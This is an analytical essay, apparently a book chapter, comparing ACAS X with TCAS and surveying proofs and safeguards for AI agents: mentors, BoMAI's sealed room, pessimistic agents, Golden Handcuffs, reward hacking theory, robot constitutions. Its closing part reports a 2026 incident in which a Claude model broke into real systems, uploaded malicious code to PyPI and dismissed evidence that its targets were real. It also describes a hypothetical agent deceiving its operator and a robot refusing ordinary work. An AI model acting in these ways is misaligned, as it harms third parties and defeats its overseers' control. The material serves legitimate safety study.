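MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed ACAS X for the FAA and compared it with TCAS in simulations. To estimate collision risk, Holland and colleagues generated millions of encounters from a model based on nine months of US radar data. They estimated alerts and reversals from more than 100,000 recorded encounters near busy airports. Asmar and Kochenderfer used 500,000 simulated encounters in which both aircraft had the same system. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports later FAA figures for a more mature version of ACAS X. The table shows the reductions relative to TCAS.

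| Comparison | Near-collision risk | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues | 59% | 50% or 59% | 65% or 68% |
| Asmar and Kochenderfer | 63% | 47% | 57% |
| FAA figures in Lee and colleagues | 17% to 54% | 52% | 46% |

Holland and colleagues give two different figures for alerts, and two for reversals, in different parts of their paper. In the later tests, the reduction in near-collision risk was 17% in a set of 75 million encounters and 54% in a set of 100,000. The large reduction in alerts is more consistent across the studies.

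Lee and colleagues, who were part of the ACAS X validation team, also searched for situations in which only one of the two systems failed. Starting from 2,700 encounters, their search program varied the pilots' manoeuvres to find the most likely failures. It found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Some of the ACAS X failures involved aircraft that were climbing or descending fast. ACAS X tends to wait longer before alerting, which avoids unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time in such cases.

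The search also found an important failure with three aircraft. Each received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and all three got the same advice, so they gained no vertical separation. The failure was caused by coordinating aircraft in pairs, which TCAS also does, and not by the optimised table.

### The Dutch evaluations

Researchers in the Netherlands tested the two systems with more variation in sensors and pilots. Van Beek (2021) studied the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS on airliners in *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa*, a Delft University of Technology master's thesis carried out at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and co-supervised by Stroeve. The Delft and NLR studies are independent of the Lincoln Laboratory work, but they used the same simulator, so they are not independent of each other.

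Van Beek ran each encounter 10,000 times with random sensor errors and pilot responses. ACAS Xa nearly always had a lower probability of a near collision than TCAS. For example, when one aircraft flew level at 7,500 feet and another climbed towards it head-on before levelling off, the probability was 1.79% with TCAS and 0.65% with ACAS Xa. But when the paths crossed at right angles at 15,000 feet, the probability was 0.37% with TCAS and 0.57% with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa was generally more sensitive to slow pilots and altimeter errors. Doubling either the average time pilots took to act or the typical altimeter error roughly doubled its near-collision probability.

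Asmar and Kochenderfer had already found a similar weakness. When one pilot took seven seconds instead of five to follow the first advice, and five instead of three to follow later advice, the risk rose by about 130% with ACAS X and 35% with TCAS. Even so, ACAS X with one slow pilot was safer than TCAS with both pilots responding on time.

Stroeve criticised the usual way of accounting for altimeter errors. Evaluators simulate an encounter once without errors, then add a random error to the final vertical distance between the aircraft. But a small error early in the encounter can change the advice the pilot receives. In one of Stroeve's examples, ACAS Xa first tells a descending pilot to keep descending, then reverses to a climb, and the aircraft miss each other by 1,376 feet. With small sensor errors, it may instead tell the pilot to descend faster, which leads to a near collision.

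Including altimeter errors throughout the simulation increased the estimated probability of a near collision in encounters with turns by 63% for ACAS Xa and 5.6% for TCAS. In encounters with changes in vertical speed, the increases were 20% for ACAS Xa and 8% for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the simulations they used to judge it. This is plausible, but Stroeve didn't test it by retuning the system with better simulations. A large percentage increase can also be small in absolute terms if the original probability was low.

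The Dutch results therefore support the Lincoln Laboratory's view that ACAS X is usually safer, but they cast doubt on the size and reliability of its advantage. Stroeve found that pilots' behaviour affected safety much more than the choice of system did. But Stroeve didn't weight the encounters by how often they occur, so the results don't measure the overall risk in real airspace.

### What formal verification found

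Simulations may miss rare failures, so other researchers turned to mathematical proof. Checking the real table is impractical because it divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, say this would produce at least half a trillion cases. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead worked out the positions from which each piece of advice is guaranteed to prevent a near collision, and checked the proofs with a computer. Their model assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant course and speed and that the pilot follows the advice within a set time.

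For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and one pilot receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Once the pilot responds and the aircraft reaches that speed, the height gained after *t* seconds is

$$
h(t)=vt-\frac{v^2}{2a}
$$

Here *v* is 25 feet per second and the acceleration *a* is a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared, so the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, the advice must come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

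Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice from a version of ACAS X then in development and found cases where the two conflicted. Such conflicts can occur without a programming error, because ACAS X minimises an average cost and so may accept a small risk of collision to avoid many unnecessary alerts. But the analysis also revealed unexpected behaviour, which developers could then examine.

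Cleaveland and colleagues extended the proofs to an aircraft that changes course or vertical speed. They treated the encounter as a game and found conditions under which a pilot can always avoid a near collision, whatever the other pilot does within certain limits. The limits are needed because no advice can guarantee escape from a much more agile aircraft. These proofs identify safe advice but don't show that every entry in the ACAS X table is safe.

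### Deployment and what the comparison supports

RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Adoption has been slow. Stroeve, in a paper that cites work from 2024, still describes TCAS II version 7.1 as the system in commercial use. None of these evaluations covers ACAS Xa in airline service, so they don't show that it had replaced TCAS by 2026. The case for ACAS X comes mainly from simulations, whereas TCAS has been in service for decades.

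The comparison favours deriving behaviour from a stated objective when designers understand the task well. Collision avoidance suits this method because a few variables describe most of what matters, radar records show how aircraft meet, and failure has a precise definition. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation, because the designers of ACAS X could learn from TCAS and kept its types of advice and its method of coordination. ACAS X also tracks other aircraft with a better filter, which Lee and colleagues thought might explain its success in one of their encounters.

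Like the two-door program with a stored threshold, ACAS X relies on a calculation that its designers ran in advance. They could run it because they left out almost everything AIXI would consider. Even the aircraft's horizontal movements appear in the table only through the estimated time to a near collision. For the drone version, which can also advise turns, they had to optimise vertical and horizontal advice separately because the combined problem was too large. The success of a model as narrow as ACAS X's is little evidence that engineers could build a general agent from a universal formula.

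A stated objective should also make a system easier to inspect, but outsiders only partly benefit. The published standard for ACAS Xa describes 362 algorithms, but not the model and penalties that produced its tables. Stroeve argues that experts can read TCAS's rules and notice when tuning has gone too far. With ACAS Xa, they must look for such mistakes mainly by testing the advice it gives.

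## Safety proved from the formula

The designers of ACAS X could define failure exactly, but nobody can define everything that might go wrong with a general agent. Some AIXI researchers have therefore looked for proofs that cover disasters nobody has described in advance. They have also used the theory to show that a popular remedy for AIXI's weaknesses is dangerous.

### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

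Thompson sampling and BayesExp explore so that, in any computable environment, their performance approaches the best possible from their current position, at least on average over time. An agent with this property is called asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if such an agent keeps having opportunities to destroy itself, it will end up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

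Suppose a robot often passes a lever that it has pulled nine times without gaining anything. A second environment could match the real one until the tenth pull and then give the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and nothing the robot has seen rules it out. If the robot never pulled the lever again, it would do badly in the second environment, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore pull a tenth time. The same argument applies after the tenth pull, and to every other plan the robot keeps having the chance to carry out, so it must try every such plan infinitely often.

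If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 100 pulls is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 4 in 100,000. The robot can avoid eventual destruction only by losing access to the lever and every other means of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, so an advanced agent with no such means would have lost much of its ability to act.

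The theorem assumes that the agent can't already get near-maximum rewards forever, since an agent in that position would have no reason to look for anything better. Thompson sampling and BayesExp try everything even without this assumption. But the conclusion is slightly weaker for these two agents, which are optimal only on average. They might survive if opportunities for self-destruction took up a smaller and smaller share of their time.

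AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has a probability of one half of never giving a reward, and otherwise gives 1 from some unknown step onwards. With the prior and discount factor that Cohen and colleagues chose, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, on a scale where a steady reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5, so the agent should try it. If the action gives nothing at step 100, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop. Cohen and colleagues considered this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

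Cleverer exploration can't solve the problem in general. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must choose between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can't find out which is which on its own without risking permanent loss, so it needs information from somewhere else.

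### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its actions for a while. Mentee calls the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount, and the probability that it calls the mentor falls towards zero. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

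Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 maze in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and a trapped agent received a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor. It also earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and another curious agent, all of which explored until they fell into traps.

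Mentee's safety guarantee covers only its exploration. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward and may cause a disaster that it wrongly considers unlikely. It may also take control of its own reward. Ring and Orseau had shown that AIXI-like agents would do this.

### BoMAI, an agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to remove an agent's motive for taking control. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its observations and rewards. It maximises only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, with no reward for any remaining steps, so power gained outside the room would come too late to increase that reward.

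The agent might still believe that events outside the room can affect its reward. The computer stores each reward in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with that memory, all the agent's experience fits a model in which its true reward is whatever the memory ends up containing. Under that model, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into arranging for someone to change the memory later. BoMAI's prior therefore penalises models for the memory they use during an episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter assumed that an accurate model needs more memory if it links rewards to events outside the room than if it treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They also assumed that the prior includes the real world. From this they proved that, with a large enough penalty, BoMAI will very probably eventually lose any ambition outside the room. The proof doesn't cover its behaviour before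 then.

In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a post about an earlier version, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the operator would get answers that look good but may not be good. He also thought that, if nothing went irreversibly wrong earlier, safety in the limit was easier to achieve than the post suggested. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI would answer no even if the true answer were yes, because a yes would make the operator leave and end the rewards. Cohen and his co-authors replied that people could safely keep adjusting a system that deceived them but had no ambitions outside its room.

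### Judging each plan by its worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that doesn't need a sealed room. It has a mentor, and it evaluates each policy by how badly that policy might turn out:

$$
\pi^{\beta} := \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}
$$

The agent forms the set 𝓜<sup>β</sup> by adding environments, starting with the one most probable to it, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds each policy's lowest value *V* across these environments and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest.

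Suppose three environments have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A bold plan is worth 1 in the first and third but only 0.1 in the second, while a cautious plan is worth 0.6 in all three. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first environment and picks the bold plan. With β = 0.95, it also considers the second, which lowers the bold plan's worst-case value to 0.1, so it picks the cautious plan. The agent may hand over to its mentor instead, and is more likely to do so the further it thinks the mentor's earnings could exceed the chosen plan's worst-case value. It always hands over if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

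The main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let *E* be such an event, and let μ be the true environment. Among the agent's hypotheses is an environment μ<sub>E</sub>, which behaves exactly like μ until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. As long as *E* hasn't happened, the agent's experience fits both equally well, so their relative weights never change. If β is high enough, μ<sub>E</sub> stays in the set, and any plan that causes *E* immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent must choose another plan or hand over. Cohen and Hutter proved that

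$$
P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause }E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}
$$

Here *w*(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment and *c<sub>E</sub>* is the weight of μ<sub>E</sub> divided by that of μ. If the mentor causes *E*, that doesn't count against the agent.

Some program must be able to detect *E* within the same limits on computing time and memory that define the agent's hypotheses, but designers don't have to describe *E* or even be able to recognise it. This is a large advantage over a handwritten rule, which covers only the harm its writer thought of.

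But the guarantee may require extreme pessimism. If the true environment has a weight of 0.01 and *c<sub>E</sub>* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act first for a long time would lower the required β, because the agent would start with more weight on the true environment. If that weight reached 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost never hands control to it. It can also do better. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But in a post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it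 starts acting, and that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism.

### How Golden Handcuffs work

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, which Ebtekar and Cohen published in April 2026, gets a similar result from an agent that maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. Rewards in the true environment lie between 0 and 1, but the designers let the agent believe that rewards as low as −*L* are possible. Golden handcuffs are pay so generous that an employee won't risk leaving, and an agent used to high rewards likewise has much to lose from trying something new.

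Suppose the agent thinks rewards can range from −9 to 1 and is getting a steady 0.9. It discovers a new plan that would probably pay a steady 1 but has a 2% chance of bringing −9 forever. The plan is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−9) = 0.80, so the agent declines it. If the agent had thought the worst possible reward was 0, it would have valued the plan at 0.98 and accepted. An agent getting only 0.7 would accept the plan even with the wider range, so the comparison with present rewards doesn't protect an agent that is doing badly.

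The second part of the design covers that case. A mentor takes control whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below. In the example, this happens if even the best plan has at least a 20% chance of bringing −9 forever, and would otherwise bring 1. As the agent receives ordinary rewards, it gives less weight to hypotheses under which a disaster would already have happened. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the expected number of these safety handovers has an upper limit, however long the agent runs. With *L* = 9, a discount factor of 0.9 and a prior weight of 0.001 for the true environment, the limit is about 620 steps.

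The agent also calls mentors at random to learn from them, with probability *t*<sup>−1/3</sup> at step *t*. The mentor then acts for a period whose length grows slowly with *t*. With a discount factor of 0.9, each period lasts about 23 steps around the millionth step, when the chance of starting one is 1% per step. On average, these periods take up at most 35% of the first million steps and 5% of the first billion.

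This is enough for the agent to learn to match its best mentor. Over the first *T* steps, for any small margin ε, the expected number of steps at which a mentor would do better than the agent by at least ε grows more slowly than *T*<sup>2/3+ε</sup>. When ε is small, running the agent for a thousand times as many steps allows only slightly more than a hundred times as many such failures, so the share of steps that are failures shrinks towards zero.

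### Why a mentor goes first

The safety theorem states that if *L* is large enough, the agent never triggers a simple event until one of its mentors has done so. An event *E* is simple if a short program can detect from the history that *E* has just occurred. Let *K*(*E*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that detects *E* this way.

For every program that fits the agent's history, the universal prior also includes a longer one that behaves identically until *E* occurs and then gives −*L* forever. No experience without *E* can refute these longer programs. The agent must therefore always give some minimum probability *p* to the possibility that *E* will bring −*L* forever. This minimum is about 2<sup>−K(E)</sup>, reduced by a constant factor. Since no other outcome is worth more than 1, the value of continuing after *E* is at most

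$$
(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-L)\;=\;1-(L+1)\,p
$$

If *L* + 1 is at least 2/*p*, this value is −1 or less. For example, when *p* is one in a million, an *L* of two million is enough. The agent acts for itself only when its best action is worth more than −1, so it can never choose an action that triggers *E* for the first time. If *E* occurs for some other reason, a mentor takes over at once and can shut the agent down. This would stop a simple and catastrophic form of reward hacking the first time it occurred.

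The required size of *L* is 2<sup>K(E)+C</sup>, where *C* is a constant that depends on the universal machine. If *C* were 10, an *L* of about a billion would cover every event that a program of 20 bits or fewer can detect. There could be up to a million such events, and none would need a handwritten rule. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this one leaves no probability of failure if its assumptions hold.

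A larger *L* also prevents the agent from repeating an accident that a mentor has caused only once. If *L* is a thousand times the minimum for *E*, the agent can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences of *E*.

The proof deliberately uses the same threat of punishment that keeps AIXI following a bad policy under a dogmatic prior. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent treats each imagined punishment as very unlikely but enormous. Its mentors can take the actions it avoids and show that nothing terrible follows. This works only if the mentors are willing to try new things, so the agent can inherit their excessive caution as well as their good sense.

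### What the guarantees cost and assume

The bound on performance becomes much weaker as *L* grows. It limits the sum of the squared differences between the best mentor's value and the agent's over *T* steps. With a single mentor, the bound includes the term 4(*L* + 2)² *T*<sup>2/3</sup> ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the prior weight of the true environment. The sum can't exceed *T* anyway, and with an *L* of a billion and a weight of 0.001, this term is larger than *T* until the agent has taken more than 10<sup>58</sup> steps, so the bound gives no information before then. The agent might do far better than the bound, but nobody has proved that it can be both this safe and useful within a realistic lifetime.

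Many harms would also need far more than 20 bits to describe, and each extra bit doubles the required *L*. A short program could sometimes learn a concept from the agent's history instead of containing a long description of it, but designers wouldn't know which harms this covered.

The proofs also assume that the true environment is in the agent's prior, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is incomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that engineers might adapt neural networks to approximate it, since large networks may resemble Solomonoff's predictor. Li and Teng's result about rare cases gives reason to doubt this, because the guarantee depends on tiny probabilities for events that have never happened, and a network could get these badly wrong with almost no effect on its training loss.

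*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examined a simpler safeguard that developers can already use, penalising an agent for departing from a network that imitates people. It found that reinforcement learning under this penalty tends to amplify the imitator's simple behaviours, even if people wouldn't behave that way. Imitating people pessimistically could solve the problem in theory, but a practical version may need new ideas. Any penalty strong enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour could also limit how far the agent surpasses people.

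Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge a similar limit. Their agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may avoid a beneficial result because no mentor has achieved it. Wyeth, who studies how AIXI-like agents should value outcomes they can't predict, found some mathematical support for pessimism about those outcomes. But he wrote in *AIXI with general utility functions* that he didn't expect it to be easy to write down a goal for such an agent that was both safe and useful.

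The mentors must be safe too. A mentor may take over halfway through a plan that the agent or another mentor began, and must avoid disaster from a position it would never have chosen. Like the guarantees for Thompson sampling and BayesExp, the performance guarantees for these agents don't account for damage already done, since they compare the agent's performance with what a mentor could achieve from the agent's current position.

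Plaut and colleagues avoid this weakness by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state and comparing their total rewards. They proved that the agent's average shortfall per step can shrink towards zero while it asks for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible. But their agent sees the full state of the world, and it must judge how similar a new state is to earlier ones to apply what it learned there. Learning also slows sharply as the number of variables describing each state grows. With ten variables, the main factor in the bound on the average shortfall falls only by about half over the first million steps.

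Ebtekar and Cohen warn that their agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, a risk that none of these calculations cover. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor, so the designers would need further safeguards outside the agent.

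## Safety from accumulated rules and safeguards

Safety engineers start with safeguards outside the agent. They assume that any part of a system can fail and add barriers until the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Interlocks instead of guarantees

Koen Holtman, who has worked on the safety of physical machines, defended this approach in an online exchange about corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist when authorised people correct it or switch it off. In 2019 Holtman proved that a particular safety layer gives an agent six formal corrigibility properties under stated conditions. The alignment researcher Alex Turner thought Holtman claimed too much in the paper's abstract. Holtman replied that engineers can lower the risk but not eliminate it, because people make mistakes, the world may be hostile, and agents must learn and act on partial observation.

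Turner asked how AIXI could distinguish a person pressing its off switch from a rock falling on it if the switch sends only a 0 or a 1. Holtman's design stops the agent on any press, whatever caused it, because Holtman didn't trust a learned system to recognise people reliably in every emergency and preferred an occasional needless stop.

For an AI that runs a paperclip factory, Holtman would combine physical barriers, human overseers with a kill switch, design measures that give the agent less reason to leave, and automatic interlocks, which stop a machine when something is out of place. He would also keep out intruders and radically new technology, so that the agent stays in conditions like those it was tested in. Turner objected that people might not survive the tests and that nobody can keep the world from changing. Holtman replied that many techniques reduce the risk, even if none removes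 it.

### How much each layer adds

Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that one failure in twenty defeats all three. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other failures. Together they miss

$$
0.05+0.95\times 0.053^3\approx 0.0501
$$

or about 5%, fifty times as many. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change this figure. A much worse one, which missed 30% of failures but didn't share the weakness, would reduce it to 1.5%.

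For this reason, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argued that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the others. They considered seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

- Developers won't accept what it costs.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
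- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The table gives the number of these conditions that apply to each technique in their summary.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 |
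| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal signals for traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
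| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks among weaker AIs and train a stronger one on the results | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five of the seven conditions, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering differ more in how they fail. Together they cover every condition except the last, though it is unclear whether developers would pay for debate.

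These entries are judgements, not experimental results, and some are questionable. For example, the summary lists iterated amplification as not prone to feigned good behaviour or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. A favourable entry can also mean only that a condition doesn't apply to a technique. Collusion between AIs can't undermine human feedback, because no second AI gives the feedback, but human feedback wouldn't prevent collusion either. Counting favourable entries therefore overstates what a combination of techniques would prevent.

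### The nearest plan that a rule doesn't cover

The calculation with three safeguards assumes that failures are accidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, argued that a strong optimiser would fail more systematically. If programmers forbid its best plan, it will choose the best one still allowed, which may be nearly the same.

Suppose a hospital robot earns reward for fast deliveries. Running through the middle of a crowded ward earns 100 points, running along its edge earns 99, and taking a safe route earns 80. If a rule bans the middle of the ward, the robot will run along the edge, which earns only 1 point less and puts patients in almost as much danger. The robot will take the safe route only when the rules exclude every dangerous route worth more than 80 points.

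Searching also weakens independent safeguards. If each harmful plan has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three, an agent that tries one plan at random will almost certainly fail. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 such plans would get through is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 63%, and for 5,000 plans it is 99%. An agent that can predict which plans the safeguards miss can choose one of them.

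The argument is weaker for an agent that searches little, or whose safe plans earn about as much as its harmful ones. It also applies more directly to lists of forbidden plans than to limits on what the agent can do. For example, a robot that has lost power can't run along the edge of the ward. Golden Handcuffs also avoids such a list, by making the agent wary of every simple event that no mentor has yet caused.

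### A theorem about what evaluators miss

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned a related worry into a theorem. They observed that developers who fix one kind of reward hacking tend to see new kinds appear in qualities that nobody measures. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. Quality *i* has a true value *w<sub>i</sub>* to the designer, but the agent acts as if its value were

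$$
\tilde w_i=\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i
$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward the evaluator gives for that quality, and is zero if the evaluator doesn't measure it. λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent. Wang and Huang proved that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, so its work is worth less to the designer than it could be.

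For example, suppose a coding agent divides its effort between passing tests, which the evaluator measures, and writing maintainable code, which it doesn't measure. Both matter equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the ideal split is half and half. With *r* = 1 for passing tests and λ = 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the tests, and the work loses 5% of its value. With λ = 0.9, it puts 99% into the tests and the loss is 23%. With λ = 0.1, the loss is only 0.1%. The theorem therefore guarantees some loss, which may be tiny or serious.

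Wang and Huang's proof also assumes that some quality receives no reward at all, which is a stronger assumption than their description suggests. They describe evaluation as finite if it produces fewer numbers than there are qualities, and they say this is true of every real evaluator. But a single score can reward every quality. If the coding agent's score were the sum of its two qualities, the agent would split its effort ideally, even though the evaluator produced only one number. Some quality often does go unrewarded, but this depends on the evaluator and is not a mathematical necessity. Wang and Huang accept that formal verification can sometimes cover everything that matters, and that the loss shrinks when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

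They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If every pair matters, ten tools require 55 checks, one for each tool and one for each of the 45 pairs. A hundred tools require 5,050. A team that can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the checks for ten tools but only 10% for a hundred. But this count gives every interaction the same importance, and a test of the final result may catch mistakes in many of them at once.

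An agent derived from one objective has the same problem if the objective leaves out something its designer values, so the theorem isn't a reason to prefer formulas over rules.

### Written rules for robots

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how effectively written rules guide the language models that control robots. They built the ASIMOV benchmark from pictures of homes and offices, hospital injury reports and science-fiction dilemmas. A model reads about a situation and decides whether an instruction, such as to leave a kitchen with the stove on, is undesirable. The researchers compared its answers with people's. They also generated sets of rules, called constitutions, by having a model describe things that could go wrong and write a rule against each.

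In a second test, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey any constitution it had. The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people under some of the 339 constitutions tested.

| Constitution | Normal model | Model with reversed values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
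| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Rules added only about four points when the model's own judgement was sound, but far more when it wasn't, which supports the engineer's view of rules as a backup. The comparison somewhat overstates the rules' benefit, because the researchers asked the model a different question when it had no rules. They asked whether the instruction was undesirable, and the reversed values directly affect the answer to that. The best constitution was also about 298,000 characters long, too long for people to review easily or for a robot to consult quickly.

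Amending the rules had mixed effects. A model amended a rule by inventing a case in which the rule gave a bad result, then revising the rule. For example, Asimov's first law forbids injuring a human, so a robot that took it literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Ten rounds of amendment raised the average of the two scores from 68.7% to 81.3% for one set of 32 rules, but lowered it from 75.1% to 67.7% for Asimov's laws. In a live demonstration, a model with generated rules refused to let someone cut a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues concluded that no constitution can be perfect and that interpreting rules requires common sense.

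A robot must also recognize whether a rule applies. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, gave models a physical limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, although the best ones identified risks described in text more than 90% of the time. A model trained on just 200 examples of a procedure for applying the limit, which was to list every object and check each one against it, broke the limit less often than any of the major models.

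Newer robots combine such rules with simpler safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a model that brings a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, and a benchmark that measures whether a model asks for human help when uncertain. Like Holtman's button, the safe stop doesn't depend on working out what the person intends.

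### Why Anthropic gave reasons as well as rules

Anthropic trains its Claude language models with a constitution too. In January 2026, the company replaced the earlier version, a list of standalone principles, with a document that mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic argued in *Claude's new constitution* that a model needs to understand the reasons for its behavior in order to act well in unforeseen situations.

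Anthropic also worried about what a model learns from following a rule in cases where the rule makes no sense. For example, a model might follow a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional topic, even when this isn't in the person's interest. It might then learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and act that way in other situations.

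The new constitution keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous acts, such as helping to make biological weapons. Firm rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and Claude should keep to them even when it can't refute an argument for breaking them. The rules only forbid actions, so Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing. Refusing wouldn't always satisfy Asimov's laws, because the first law also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction.

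But these firm rules apply only when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that it would be doing something they forbid. If a model wrongly concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it may do real damage without recognising that it is doing something forbidden.

### Models that discounted the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret in a fictional company's computer and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described three of the incidents in July, when the company thought they were closer to operational failures. The later assessment also found biased reasoning and recklessness.

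In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept describing the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real.

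The model had only partial information, but it had enough to act better. When researchers paused a replay of the incident and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model put the probability at 5%. If attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as finding the secret is good, the expected harm at 5% is at least five times the expected benefit, so the model should have stopped even on its own estimate. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2%. A Bayesian agent would change its estimate because of new evidence, not because it had already chosen a plan.

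### Which rule would have helped?

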